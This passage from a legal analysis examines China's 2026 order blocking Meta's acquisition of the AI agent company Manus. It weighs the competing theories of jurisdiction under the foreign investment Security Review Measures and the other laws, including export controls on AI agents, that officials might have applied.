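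Parties have more options before a decision than after it. Before the decision, they can consult the office, argue in their filing that the investment is harmless, answer the office's questions, change or withdraw their plan, and accept conditions. Chambers therefore advises companies to focus their efforts on this stage.

That advice is sensible for a buyer who has not yet paid, but it was less useful to Meta because the Measures are written for parties still waiting for permission. Withdrawing from a completed purchase means undoing it, which a prohibition also requires. Clearance with conditions was the only route that might have left Meta as the owner, and there is no public evidence that either side proposed it.

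Filing early also carried a risk for a company in Manus's position. Morgan Lewis argues that approaching the authorities early is almost always less burdensome than reversing a deal, but also that American regulators may treat China's claim of authority over a company that has moved abroad as evidence that the company is still Chinese. A filing in Beijing could have given them the same kind of evidence. Manus had closed its Chinese services and its backers had already faced questions from the US Treasury, so it had reason to avoid a Chinese review, even if the law required one.

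### Whether the order was a first

Lawyers and journalists have called the Manus order a first in different senses. Dechert makes the broadest claim, that it was the screening body's first publicly disclosed prohibition of any kind. Zhou calls it "likely the first publicly reported prohibition" of a foreign acquisition in artificial intelligence under the Measures. Morgan Lewis describes it as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The regulatory news service MLex wrote in *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) that it appeared to be the first proactively disclosed case since the 2021 rules in which the authorities both blocked a deal and ordered the parties to unwind it.

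All four claims concern only publicly known cases. The Measures require the office to notify the parties of a decision, but not to tell anyone else. It may have prohibited other purchases in private, and some buyers may have withdrawn after a warning, before any prohibition was issued. The claims are credible as long as they include the word "publicly", because no one outside the government can know whether this was "the first AI deal that China blocked on security grounds".

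Among published cases, Manus was probably also the first completed deal that the office ordered undone. MLex comes closest to saying so, but parties can also unwind an agreement that they have signed but not yet carried out. The claim therefore also depends on a judgement about when the sale closed. The evidence favours a completed sale, although Dechert and Zhou both call the acquisition "proposed".

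Zhou mentions two landmark cases, Coca-Cola's bid for the Chinese juice maker Huiyuan and the American investment firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker Xugong. Both came before the Measures, so neither disproves the claims. MOFCOM blocked the Coca-Cola bid in 2009 under competition law, so that case was not a security review.

### Whether the rules have changed since April 2026

The Measures appear unchanged since the office issued its order. Zhou described the same three stages in June 2026, and Dechert's guide, which also postdates the order, gives the same limits of 15 and 30 working days for the first two. The NDRC's rule-making plan for the year, as GMT8 Press listed it in *The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) releases the work plan* (2026), has nine items, and the Measures are not among them.

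In June the NDRC asked for public comments on changes to two other rules, according to Lexis China's *NDRC to Revise Administrative Measures for Work-for-Relief Programs of China* (2026). One governs administrative reconsideration at the NDRC, the remedy that article 35 seems to deny Meta. Revising that rule would not open security reviews to challenge, because a ministerial rule cannot override a statute.

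The Security Review Measures are separate from the similarly named rules on foreign takeovers of domestic companies, although a purchase may have to comply with both. On 23 July, Meng Huating, who heads MOFCOM's foreign investment department, said the ministry would speed up its revision of the takeover rules, according to a Chinese business newspaper's *商务部：将加快修订出台关于外国投资者并购境内企业的规定* (2026). A government action plan calls for the same revision, according to MLex's *China unveils action plan to stabilize, optimize foreign investment* (2026).

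The NDRC has also replaced its 2017 measures on outbound investment with a version that took effect on 1 December 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). That change does not affect the review of foreign investment in China.

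## How a Singapore company came under a Chinese investment rule

The Security Review Measures govern foreign investment "within China". Meta is American, and whichever company it bought seems to have been registered in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The order does not explain how such a purchase counts as an investment in China.

Article 2 of the Measures covers investment made "directly or indirectly", but its general definition and each of the three forms of investment it lists include the Chinese word for "domestic" or "within the territory" (境内). "Indirectly" therefore allows the office to cover investments made by different routes, such as through a chain of holding companies. On an ordinary reading, the investment must still end up in China.

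The Foreign Investment Law, the parent statute, follows the same pattern. Its article 2 covers shares, equity and "other similar interests" in companies within China, which is slightly wider than the Measures, but its catch-all is narrower. The Measures cover investment "by other means", while the Law covers only other means prescribed by a statute, an administrative regulation or the State Council. Meta could have argued that the Measures, as a ministerial order, cannot widen the statute's definition. The office could have replied that the State Council approved the Measures.

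Lawyers and state-linked commentators have connected the sale to China in three ways:

- **The surviving-company argument:** Meta gained indirect control of a company that still existed in China.
- **The single-transaction argument:** moving the staff, technology and business out of China and then selling them to Meta were two parts of one deal.
- **The origin argument:** it was enough that the technology, people and data came from China, whatever had happened to the Chinese companies.

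No official source states which of these arguments the office adopted. Chambers, which has the fullest discussion of jurisdiction, acknowledges that the decision does not identify "the precise statutory bridge" between Manus's Chinese connections and the review. The choice matters most to other companies, because the surviving-company argument covers only sellers that leave a company behind in China, while the origin argument could cover almost any business whose product began there.

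### A company left behind in Beijing

The surviving-company argument fits the text best. If an American company buys a Cayman Islands parent that owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a Beijing company, the buyer has indirectly acquired the shares of a domestic company. That satisfies article 2, and full ownership of the parent satisfies the test of actual control in article 4. The argument holds only if a Chinese company still existed at the time of the sale, belonged to whatever Meta bought, and did business in one of the sensitive fields.

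Accounts conflict on the first of these facts. According to Morgan Lewis, Manus had dissolved its original Chinese entity, and the NDRC asserted jurisdiction anyway. If so, the argument that a surviving Chinese company gave the NDRC jurisdiction can't rest on that entity, which was the most obvious candidate. But Morgan Lewis does not name the dissolved company or cite any record of its dissolution. Its chronology is also unreliable. It places Manus's American venture funding after the restructuring, but Benchmark invested before the headquarters moved.

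Company records contradict the claim. The Wire China found that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was still on the register in January 2026, after the sale. Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025) reports from registry data that a second Beijing company, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, dates from July 2023 and that its sole owner was Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) Limited. In May 2025 Xiao Hong became its legal representative, and its registered capital doubled from $10 million to $20 million. This was weeks after Benchmark's investment, so some of the new money may have been meant for Beijing, although registered capital does not show how much the owner has paid in.

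In *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), three lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, treat Red Butterfly as the more important of the two companies. They say it launched Manus, sits under a Cayman company and a Hong Kong company, and has a subsidiary in Wuhan. In their account, the group moved its core business abroad but kept the Chinese companies open with the rest of the business.

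Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that Meta promised to wind down Manus's remaining operations in China, which also suggests that Manus still had operations there at the time.

On this evidence, at least one Chinese company, and probably two, still existed when Meta bought Manus. Morgan Lewis may have used "dissolved" loosely to describe a company that had lost its staff and main business. A Chinese company may also have been deregistered between January 2026 and the publication of the firm's article in May, but that would have been too late to affect the sale.

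The second fact, that the surviving company belonged to what Meta bought, is much less certain and may be true of only one of the two Beijing companies. Xiao was the second-largest shareholder of Beijing Butterfly Effect in his own name, so buying an offshore parent would not have transferred his shares. Chinese start-ups often tie a company like this to an offshore parent by contract, but accounts of the case don't mention any such contracts. Red Butterfly had a single owner in Hong Kong, so it would have passed to Meta if Meta bought the Cayman company at the top.

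Meta might not have acquired Red Butterfly if it bought only the Singapore company, which is how Withers describes the purchase. Peng, Shen and Sun place the companies above Red Butterfly in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, not Singapore. If their account is complete, buying the Singapore company alone would have left Red Butterfly with its Cayman parent.

The argument would be even weaker if Meta bought no shares. Geopolitechs' *Expert Close to MOFCOM* describes the deal as an "acquihire" designed to avoid antitrust scrutiny and security review. In such a deal, the buyer takes neither equity nor control, and the target formally remains an independent company. Meta called the deal an acquisition and promised to close the Chinese operations. Both suggest that it took equity or control, but Meta has not published the contract.

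The third fact is a problem for the office because, if the Chinese companies had kept only minor business, it is hard to see why their change of owner threatened national security. The surviving-company argument may bring the sale within article 2, but it does not easily explain why the office would block the purchase of a worldwide business because of what remained in Beijing.

### The move and the sale as one transaction

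Peng, Shen and Sun avoid that difficulty by dating the start of the transaction earlier. In their account, Manus decided in June 2025 to move its headquarters to Singapore while a Beijing company still held the core business. The group then moved key staff and technology abroad in stages and sold the relocated business to Meta. Each step was formally separate, but together they moved the core business from China to American ownership. They conclude that regulators will treat such steps as one arrangement, even if the first transfer was only between companies that the founders controlled.

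This argument relies on the phrase "directly or indirectly" in article 2 and on the article's reference to acquiring the "shares or assets" of a domestic company. Before the move, the engineers' work and the business belonged, at least in part, to a company in Beijing. If the steps are treated as a single transaction, Meta acquired a domestic company's assets through Singapore. On that reading, what was left in China no longer matters much, and an emptied Beijing company is even evidence of the transfer.

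The argument depends on what the Chinese companies handed over, and there is little public information about this. The press documented the relocation of core staff, but employees are not assets that a company can sell, unlike software and the rights in it. Withers considers it "very likely" that the restructuring included a transfer of intellectual property to the Singapore companies, which is a reasonable guess.

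Sources also differ on when a Singapore company took over the product. According to Asia Times, Chinese media reported that Manus switched its operating company to Butterfly Effect Pte. in June and July 2025, but the privacy policy had named that company since the launch in March. If the Singapore company had owned the product from the start, Manus would have had less to transfer in the summer. But the company named in a privacy policy as handling users' data need not own the code, so both accounts may be right.

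The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta could be linked by intention or by their combined effect. The evidence of intention is weak. Manus moved about six months before the sale, which the two sides reportedly agreed in about ten days. It may have moved to become saleable to Americans in general, but no published evidence shows that it had Meta or any other buyer in mind. Peng, Shen and Sun describe the sale as part of the arrangement, but they base their conclusion mainly on the arrangement's overall effect. A test of effect is easier to meet and covers many more deals, because any later sale of a relocated business completes its movement into foreign hands. Peng, Shen and Sun do not discuss how much time would have to pass before the two steps became separate.

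Cui Fan, the professor who advises the Ministry of Commerce, also focused on the earlier transfer when he wrote about the case in January. He thought regulators mainly needed to examine which technologies Manus's Chinese companies had transferred abroad, when and how, rather than whether technology owned in Singapore or the Cayman Islands was passing to Americans. His view supports the importance of the move, but it also suggests that the sale to Meta was a separate matter, contrary to the single-transaction argument.

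The remedy does not fit the argument very well either. If the investment began with the transfer out of Beijing, restoring the earlier situation, as article 12 requires, would mean returning the business to Beijing. But Manus separated from Meta and continued to operate from Singapore. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Ministry of Commerce, told state television after the order that the prohibition applied specifically to the original transaction, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. The office may have considered the whole history when it assessed the danger and then reversed only the last step. That would be a sensible use of its discretion, but it would treat the move as background to the investment rather than part of it.

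### Chinese origin as enough by itself

Morgan Lewis calls the principle behind the origin argument "origin over domicile". In its account, the NDRC looked at where the technology was developed, where the engineers gained their expertise and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese entity. The firm says these all pointed to China, so the company's current address did not matter. The argument does not depend on a surviving company or a connected series of transfers.

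Morgan Lewis says the order established this principle, but the order contains no reasoning to support that. The firm may also have settled on such a broad principle because it thought no Chinese company survived, in which case the office would have had to rely on something else. The records show that one did survive, so the office may have had a narrower basis. Even Morgan Lewis's version does not rely on origin alone, since one of its three factors is the transfer of intellectual property out of China.

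The best textual support for the origin argument is in article 4, which lists "key technologies" and important information technology. A technology can be important to China wherever its owner is registered. Article 2 supports the argument only through the words "indirectly" and "by other means", and both appear with the words "within China". Work done in Beijing in 2024 shows that there was once an activity in China, but not that Meta invested in one in December 2025.

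The facts behind the argument are comparatively well documented, though not everything commentators include is. Chinese engineers built the first version of the agent in China. Xu Shan, who works on international development at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, acknowledged that high-value work such as core algorithm development became increasingly concentrated in Singapore after the move. Some of what Meta bought was therefore presumably made in Singapore.

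The language models are a clearer exception, because Manus ran mainly on an American one, Claude. Zhou Mi compared Manus on television to a manager who divides a user's task into parts and assigns them to different models. The Chinese contribution was the software that did this and the knowledge of the people who wrote it.

The claim about data is the weakest. Zhou writes that the systems reportedly depended on significant amounts of data connected to China, and a business columnist quoted by Asia Times claims that much of it came from Chinese users. Neither gives a figure. Manus may have held Chinese data from before it blocked mainland users, or from the Chinese version of its browser extension, Monica, but the public evidence does not show how much.

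Chambers argues that China's claim rests on activity that took place in China, not on an "abstract 'Chinese bloodline'", so it stops short of the pure origin argument. In its reading, Meta's purchase triggered the review, but the legal basis was the earlier work in China and the Chinese companies that did it. It says the authorities used their power over both to affect a deal abroad.

This distinction explains why officials took an interest in December 2025 and not before. It fits the Measures less well, because they authorise the office to prohibit an investment. If the purchase was only a trigger, some other event must have been the investment, and Chambers does not clearly identify one. It says that officials recharacterised the purchase as an indirect investment in a project in China, so the argument again depends on the meaning of "indirectly". Power over people and companies in China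 would help the office enforce a decision, but it does not determine whether the Measures covered the sale.

### What the order meant by the "Manus project"

Several lawyers look for the answer in the order's reference to the Manus "project" rather than to a legal entity. O'Melveny says the order used this wording "as if to underscore" that China was looking past corporate formalities to the Chinese business behind them. Chambers goes further, arguing that Manus remained almost the same product, technology and team while its companies changed, and that "project" describes this continuity.

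If that is right, the word supports both the single-transaction argument and the origin argument. A project can remain the same project after moving from Beijing to Singapore, whereas a Singapore company cannot have started as a Beijing one. The word would also let the office avoid stating which company Meta had bought, which outsiders could not determine either.

But the lawyers may be reading too much into the wording. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* translates the order as blocking "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project", where the project is Manus itself. Xinhua's official English version prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", which makes the acquisition the project. Both could be translations of the same Chinese phrase, because Chinese puts modifiers before the noun and has no articles to show which words belong together.

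In Xinhua's version, "project" means little more than "deal" or "case". That would be normal in a notice from an agency that regularly handles investment projects. Withers, for instance, uses "foreign investment projects" as the ordinary term for what China's older approval system classified. Article 2 of the Measures uses the word (项目) only for new projects, and refers to "shares or assets" for acquisitions. The order's wording therefore does not come from the acquisitions part of the definition, which best fits Meta's purchase.

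State-linked outlets did not treat the word as important. CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) calls Manus a "platform", and Crellin quotes a translation that refers only to "foreign investment in Manus". Yuyuan Tantian had a strong incentive to present the legal case well, but it left the word out of its paraphrase.

Chambers is inconsistent about how much the word proves. It first says that the wording "may indicate" a broad view of what was under review, and that the decision does not specify which companies, assets or people belonged to the project. A few paragraphs later it says the choice of word "was not casual". The cautious passage is the better guide. The order is not limited to shares in a named company, which is compatible with all three arguments about jurisdiction.

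### The explanation in state-linked media

The Chinese government did not publish its own explanation of why the Measures applied, but state-linked media offered one. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, issued a commentary on the day of the order. Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-affiliated social media account, followed on 30 April with a longer article that quoted Shen Ziying, one of the three JT&N lawyers.

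In that article, Shen argues from article 4 that Meta and Manus had to file before the deal went ahead, and that neither did. Shen reasons that a general-purpose AI agent is an important information technology and a key technology, and that Meta would gain actual control of the company that makes it. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, made the same complaint and said Meta would have 100% control, according to Asia Times.

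This argument omits a step. Article 4 determines which foreign investments the parties must file, and it applies only to transactions that are already foreign investments under article 2. Even if Manus was a key technology and Meta had complete control of it, the purchase had to be an investment within China before anyone had a duty to file.

Yuyuan Tantian fills this gap with what it calls look-through review, in which officials judge the whole transaction by where the technology, staff and data came from. If these came from China, and the deal might transfer critical capabilities abroad, the purchase counts as foreign investment even though the seller is a Singapore company. Yuyuan Tantian says officials used the security review because it can consider all the elements of a deal together, whereas export controls and data rules each cover only one.

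In this form, look-through review is the origin argument with an added condition about harm. The CCTV commentary, which also sounds official, gives a slightly different reason, closer to the single-transaction argument. In it, an unnamed lawyer said that Manus had gradually moved its core business abroad, leaving its Chinese company with minor operations. The lawyer said the later sale fell within the review even if the first transfer was between companies controlled by the founders.

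CCTV, Yuyuan Tantian and the law firm's article are also not independent sources for the legal argument. The unnamed lawyer's argument matches the article by Peng, Shen and Sun on almost every point, including the transfers between companies controlled by the founders, and Yuyuan Tantian also quotes Shen. Much of the public legal case likely comes from a single law firm, though this is unconfirmed.

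The government researchers' comments carry some weight. Zhu works for an institution under the NDRC, Zhou Mi for one under the Ministry of Commerce, and Xu for a state research institute, so they were unlikely to contradict the official position. But none of the three is reported to have taken part in the review. Their comments show which explanation state institutions were willing to let the public hear, but are weaker evidence of how the office reasoned.

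The Measures do not mention look-through review or the related phrase "substance over form". Peng, Shen and Sun defend both as common features of security reviews around the world. Many such systems do look behind holding companies, but usually to find out who really owns the buyer or whether a foreign seller has a domestic business under it. Looking through a Singapore company to work its employees once did in Beijing goes considerably further than looking through a Cayman company to a working business there, which would be ordinary.

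Shen also said officials would assess whether the algorithms were critical technology, whether moving staff would transfer technical abilities abroad, and whether the data included sensitive Chinese information. These concerns are reasons for wanting to stop the sale, but they do not determine whether the Measures applied to it.

The accusation that nobody filed is more specific and probably true, at least for the period before the sale. Withers adds that not filing was common because, with no specific penalty for it, most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing before a deal closed. The lack of a filing is therefore weak evidence that Meta was trying to hide the purchase from China.

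### Meta's position and the missing limit

In March 2026, when officials were already questioning the founders, Meta said that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a positive outcome, according to Quartz (2026). After the order, Meta still maintained that the deal was legal but did not publish a legal argument. Its phrase "applicable law" could mean either that it thought it had satisfied the Chinese rules or that it thought they did not apply.

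Manus was similarly careful in August, when it told users that it was separating from Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). With this wording, Manus acknowledged that it had to obey without conceding that the sale had been unlawful.

Meta's best argument under the text of the rule is that it invested in Singapore. By December 2025 the team and headquarters were outside China, the product was not available in mainland China, and a Singapore company supplied it. The argument is good if Meta bought only that company, but much weaker if it bought the Cayman parent and Red Butterfly came with it. Meta knows which it bought, and the office presumably does too.

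A broader objection is that the test has no clear limit. Chambers, which is sympathetic to the decision, admits that it is hard to say in advance how much connection to China is enough. Lawyers also disagree on whether the connection must be current. Zhou refers to key personnel who "remain closely connected" to China and to data and operations that retain a substantial link, but for technology he mentions only where it was developed. O'Melveny warns companies whose technology, founders or research facilities originate in China or maintain connections with it. Morgan Lewis counts the place of development regardless of where the company is now.

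If only current links count, a start-up that leaves China completely will eventually be free to sell itself, but if origin counts by itself, it may never be free to do so. A company can sell its Chinese subsidiary, move its staff and delete its Chinese data, but it cannot change where it wrote the first version of its software. The Measures do not specify whether rewriting the software abroad or spending ten years in Singapore would make a difference.

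When the Measures came out in December 2020, the law firm Han Kun wrote in *乍暗乍明云里月*, a commentary comparing them with investment reviews in other countries, that their rough drafting and vague clauses had left investors confused and guessing. The Manus order did not make the Measures clearer, because it gave no reasons and so shows only that this one transaction was not compliant. Xu, however, said that the case clarified the boundary between compliance and non-compliance.

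One argument for leaving the limit vague is that a published threshold, such as a maximum number of employees in China, would show companies exactly what to move before a sale. Morgan Lewis suggests that letting the sale stand would have shown others how to avoid the review. From the office's point of view, uncertainty discourages such planning, but it also makes things harder for companies that want to obey the rules and cannot tell whether they apply.

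Jurisdiction over foreign deals is less certain under the Measures than under European merger rules, because the Measures have no turnover threshold or comparable test for a purchase abroad that affects China. Chambers recalls that in 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. The European rules applied because the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion and each had more than €250 million of turnover within the European Community, figures both could check before they signed.

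### The comparison with TikTok

Chinese commentators often answer such criticism by pointing to American practice, and TikTok is the obvious example. ByteDance, its Chinese-controlled owner, is registered in the Cayman Islands. It bought the American app Musical.ly and merged it into what became TikTok's US business, and American officials reviewed the purchase years after it closed. In both the TikTok and Manus cases, regulators acted despite an offshore registration and a completed sale.

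The American case had a much clearer link to the reviewing country. Chambers, which compares the two cases, describes an acquired American business, American users and their data, and operations that continued in the United States. TikTok had about 170 million American users by the time its challenge to a later law reached the Supreme Court. Washington did not need to rely on where engineers had written the first version of Musical.ly. To link Manus to China, Beijing had to rely on a company with little left in it or on work already done.

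The American order covered only the assets and user data of TikTok's business in the United States, so ByteDance could still run the app elsewhere. But the Chinese order covered all of Manus, whose customers were almost all outside China.

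## The other laws that were considered

The Security Review Office used one body of law, but MOFCOM's statement of January 2026 had also named the rules on export controls, technology import and export, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers, and cross-border mergers and acquisitions. Press reports later added competition, tax and currency rules. No Chinese authority has announced a breach of any of these laws. Chambers calls them "potential range", meaning laws that officials might have applied, and warns against treating the list as a finding that the sale was illegal.

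Most of these laws fit Manus's move from Beijing to Singapore better than they fit Meta's purchase. Manus and its founders could therefore have been penalized for a breach, but Meta would still have owned the company.

### Technology export control

China controls technology exports under the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue with two lists. Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list, and exporters need a licence for anything on the restricted list. A transfer between related companies can count as an export, so long before Meta was involved, Beijing Butterfly Effect could have needed a licence to give its software to the Singapore company.

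MOFCOM's statement mentioned export controls separately from technology import and export because China regulates them under two systems. The ministries' Announcement No. 28 of 2025, which amended the catalogue, assigns technologies with both civilian and military uses to the export control system. Chambers, O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis do not argue that Manus had a military use, so the catalogue was more relevant than the export control system.

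The catalogue in force when Meta bought Manus dated from 2023. The ministries had amended it on 15 July 2025, at about the time Manus was moving its staff. They added a technology for making battery cathodes, removed three entries and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Morgan Lewis found no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents in the amended catalogue.

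Of the restricted items, lawyers cite 086501X most often, but they describe it differently. Morgan Lewis calls it a control on technology for "personalized information push services", added in 2020 to cover recommendation algorithms. Chambers describes an entry on information processing that includes speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Most likely, 086501X is one broad entry with several parts, and each firm describes the part it considers closest to Manus.

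Neither part fits an AI agent well. A recommendation algorithm uses people's behaviour to choose what to show them next, whereas Manus plans and carries out tasks. Morgan Lewis concludes that the item "does not neatly cover" the software that coordinates an agent's work or plans its use of tools. The speech controls fit even less well because of the language restriction, since Manus made its product for customers outside China.

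Some Chinese lawyers thought the catalogue might still apply. The AI-generated digest published with Caixin's article cites Jason Jia, a senior consultant at the law firm Zhong Lun, as saying that Manus used restricted technologies, including ones for pushing personalised information to users and learning their preferences. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners argued that the layers Manus had built itself might be restricted even though it had no foundation model of its own.

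These arguments are plausible for parts of the product. If Manus learned what each user liked, the code for that feature might have needed a licence while the planning software did not. MOFCOM could then have objected to the export of one feature, which is a weak basis for stopping the sale of a whole company. Chambers says the public materials cannot show whether any of Manus's technology was on the list.

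Even a clear breach of export controls would not have cancelled the sale, because, as O'Melveny points out, these controls do not deal with the ownership of a business and give regulators no power to unwind a transaction. Export controls work best before a transfer. China added the control on recommendation algorithms in 2020, the year the United States ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business. This gave China a say over any sale that included the app's algorithm. A similar amendment in January 2026 would have come about six months after the Manus team reached Singapore.

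### The draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding AI agents to the catalogue. Their joint announcement, 商务部 (2026), covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. They invited comments until 15 November.

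Agents appear on both proposed lists. The ban would cover agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Manus sells subscriptions to the general public abroad, so the ban would not apply to it.

The restricted list comes much closer. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, gives the thresholds for a new item, 266505X. Agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of these tests:

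- **Planning:** the agent can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it and 90% success in the steps themselves.
- **Cooperation:** at least 60 agents can work together at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with a consistency rate of at least 85%.
- **Tool use:** the agent supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses correctly at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

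A separate set of conditions covers agents that make very fast decisions in changing situations, such as strategy games or military operations. Manus does not do that kind of work. The draft's thresholds for large models would not apply either, since Manus trained no foundation model.

Planning and tool use are the core of what Manus does, so the draft would cover its type of technology, which the existing catalogue does not clearly do. It is less clear whether Manus itself would exceed the thresholds, because success rates depend on the tasks in the test and 荣 does not specify any. The version that Meta bought in 2025 is less certain to exceed them than the more capable agents of late 2026. 荣 expects the planning, cooperation and tool-use tests to affect mainly the agent frameworks of large developers such as Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

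The restricted technology must also leave China, which a MOFCOM spokesperson described as the main test in answers published with the draft. Installing a restricted model abroad would count, though companies using their own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence. Letting foreign customers use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports this distinction. If the same approach applies to agents, a Beijing company could sell Manus subscriptions to Americans without a licence, but would need one to transfer restricted software to an affiliate in Singapore.

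One duty already applies. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and exports that had begun but not finished are included. 商务部 requires registration when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- a company licenses domestic technology for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of domestic technology; or
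- MOFCOM expressly asks for it.

The rule on a change of controller is the closest to Meta's purchase, because it can treat a company takeover as an export that the parties must register, but it applies only to domestic technology. If Butterfly Effect had already transferred its software to Singapore, that transfer would have needed registration, while the later sale to Meta might not have. Registration also only informs the ministry of an export, whereas a licence system would let the ministry refuse it.

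The announcement does not expressly mention engineers who move abroad and write new software there. Such a move may not need registration unless the engineers transfer existing rights or MOFCOM makes a specific request. 荣 sees the State Council's new outbound investment regulation, in force since 1 July 2026, as the tool for controlling a company's people and shares, while the catalogue specifies which technologies matter.

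The draft came too late to apply to Meta's purchase, but it supports Morgan Lewis's view of the old catalogue. If 086501X already covered agents, the ministries would have had less reason to write a new item for them, although they may have wanted to make an unclear rule explicit. 荣 says the Manus case played an important part in the change. The MOFCOM spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, region or entity.

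### Data sent abroad

Chambers cites two articles of the Data Security Law that could have applied. Article 24 provides for security reviews of data, and article 31 covers the transfer abroad of "important data", an official category for data that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked. The Regulations on the Administration of Network Data Security, in force since January 2025, add duties for companies that receive data and for the handling of important data in a merger or restructuring. The CAC, China's internet regulator, oversees the security assessments for transfers abroad.

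To use these rules, officials would have had to identify important data, or personal information about people in China, that had left the country. The relocation to Singapore and the later integration with Meta could both have involved such a transfer. Because Manus had blocked users in mainland China, the Chinese version of Monica, its browser extension, is a more obvious source of such data than the agent. However, no public evidence shows that Monica's data went to Meta.

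Jia also pointed to the technical data that passed between the group's companies, according to the Caixin digest. This could include material unrelated to users, such as test results or records of how the agent performed. Officials would still have had to show that the data belonged to a regulated category.

Data rules would have let regulators act against an unlawful data transfer, but O'Melveny says these rules, like export controls, give them no power to reverse a sale. Meta could therefore have kept Manus even if it had lost access to Chinese data.

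### Outbound investment and foreign takeovers

Outbound investment rules govern Chinese investors who put money or other assets into businesses abroad. The main rules at the time of the sale were the NDRC's Order No. 11 and MOFCOM's Order No. 3. Chambers says they could have applied if a company in China had contributed capital, equity, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore company.

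The relevant event would again have come before Meta's purchase, either when the founders set up the Singapore company in 2023 or when they moved the business in 2025. If foreign investors supplied the money and the Singapore company's own staff wrote the software, Beijing Butterfly Effect may have invested nothing abroad. If Beijing Butterfly Effect handed over its code, in exchange for shares or otherwise, it may have needed to complete both ministries' procedures. The public record of the restructuring doesn't have enough detail to show which happened.

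China's outbound investment rules regulate the Chinese investor, so they would have given officials a claim against the Beijing company. Meta, an American buyer, was not making an outbound investment from China. Officials could have used a breach to put pressure on Xiao Hong, the chief executive, who was still a shareholder in the Beijing company, but a breach alone would not have given them a reason to take Manus away from Meta.

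The rules on foreign takeovers apply when a foreign investor buys a domestic company or its assets. Chambers cites article 11 of these rules, which requires MOFCOM's approval for "round-trip" acquisitions, where people or companies in China set up a company abroad and use it to buy a related business at home.

This could have happened if the founders' offshore group bought the business of Beijing Butterfly Effect, but the known facts are only weak evidence that it did. Xiao still held shares in that company in his own name in January 2026, so the offshore group had not bought all of it. The second Beijing company, Red Butterfly, was wholly foreign-owned, but its Hong Kong parent may have founded it rather than taken it over. The offshore group could still have bought Beijing Butterfly Effect's assets.

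Article 11 fits Meta's purchase poorly, because Meta was not a company that Manus's founders had set up abroad, and the company it bought was outside China. The takeover rules might have helped officials challenge an early step in the restructuring, before any American buyer was involved.

### Competition law

Of the alternatives, only competition law could have dealt directly with the sale. China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, so SAMR, the competition authority, would have had to show that the sale had such an effect, but not that Meta had invested in China.

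Companies must normally notify SAMR of a merger if their turnover exceeds set thresholds. Manus had left the Chinese market and probably earned too little there to meet them. But O'Melveny explains that SAMR can also review a merger below the thresholds when there is evidence of competitive harm.

Structuring the deal as an acquihire would not necessarily have protected it either. According to the Caixin digest, You Yunting, a senior partner at the Shanghai law firm DeBund, said regulators would look at the substance of such a deal and could investigate if Meta gained decisive influence over Manus and the deal affected China's market for AI services.

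That second condition would have been hard to prove. Manus offered no service in mainland China, and the version it had planned with Alibaba's Qwen team never appeared. SAMR would probably have had to argue that Manus might have returned and competed there, or that its sale strengthened Meta in a way that affected Chinese customers.

Chambers also suggests that a large American company might buy a promising start-up to remove a potential competitor, but it presents this mainly as a danger to China's AI industry. Losing a good company to a foreign buyer can be a serious matter for industrial policy without reducing competition in any Chinese market. SAMR would have needed evidence of reduced competition.

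If SAMR had found that evidence, it could have gone as far as the Security Review Office did. The Anti-Monopoly Law allows SAMR to prohibit a harmful merger, and to order companies that have merged unlawfully to dispose of shares or assets and restore the situation before the merger. O'Melveny stresses that this route would have required a long review, supporting evidence, and a published decision giving SAMR's reasons.

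### Tax and currency rules

Only press reports connect tax and currency rules to the case. Chambers traces the claim to a February 2026 brief by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, but the brief was relaying press reports and so does not independently confirm them.

Chambers identifies the tax and currency provisions that might have applied. The tax provisions are article 47 of the Enterprise Income Tax Law and a 2015 announcement on indirect transfers, which can allow China to tax the sale of an offshore company when the real purpose is to sell Chinese assets without paying Chinese tax. The currency provisions are the foreign exchange regulations and a 2014 circular under which Chinese residents register offshore companies that they use to raise money.

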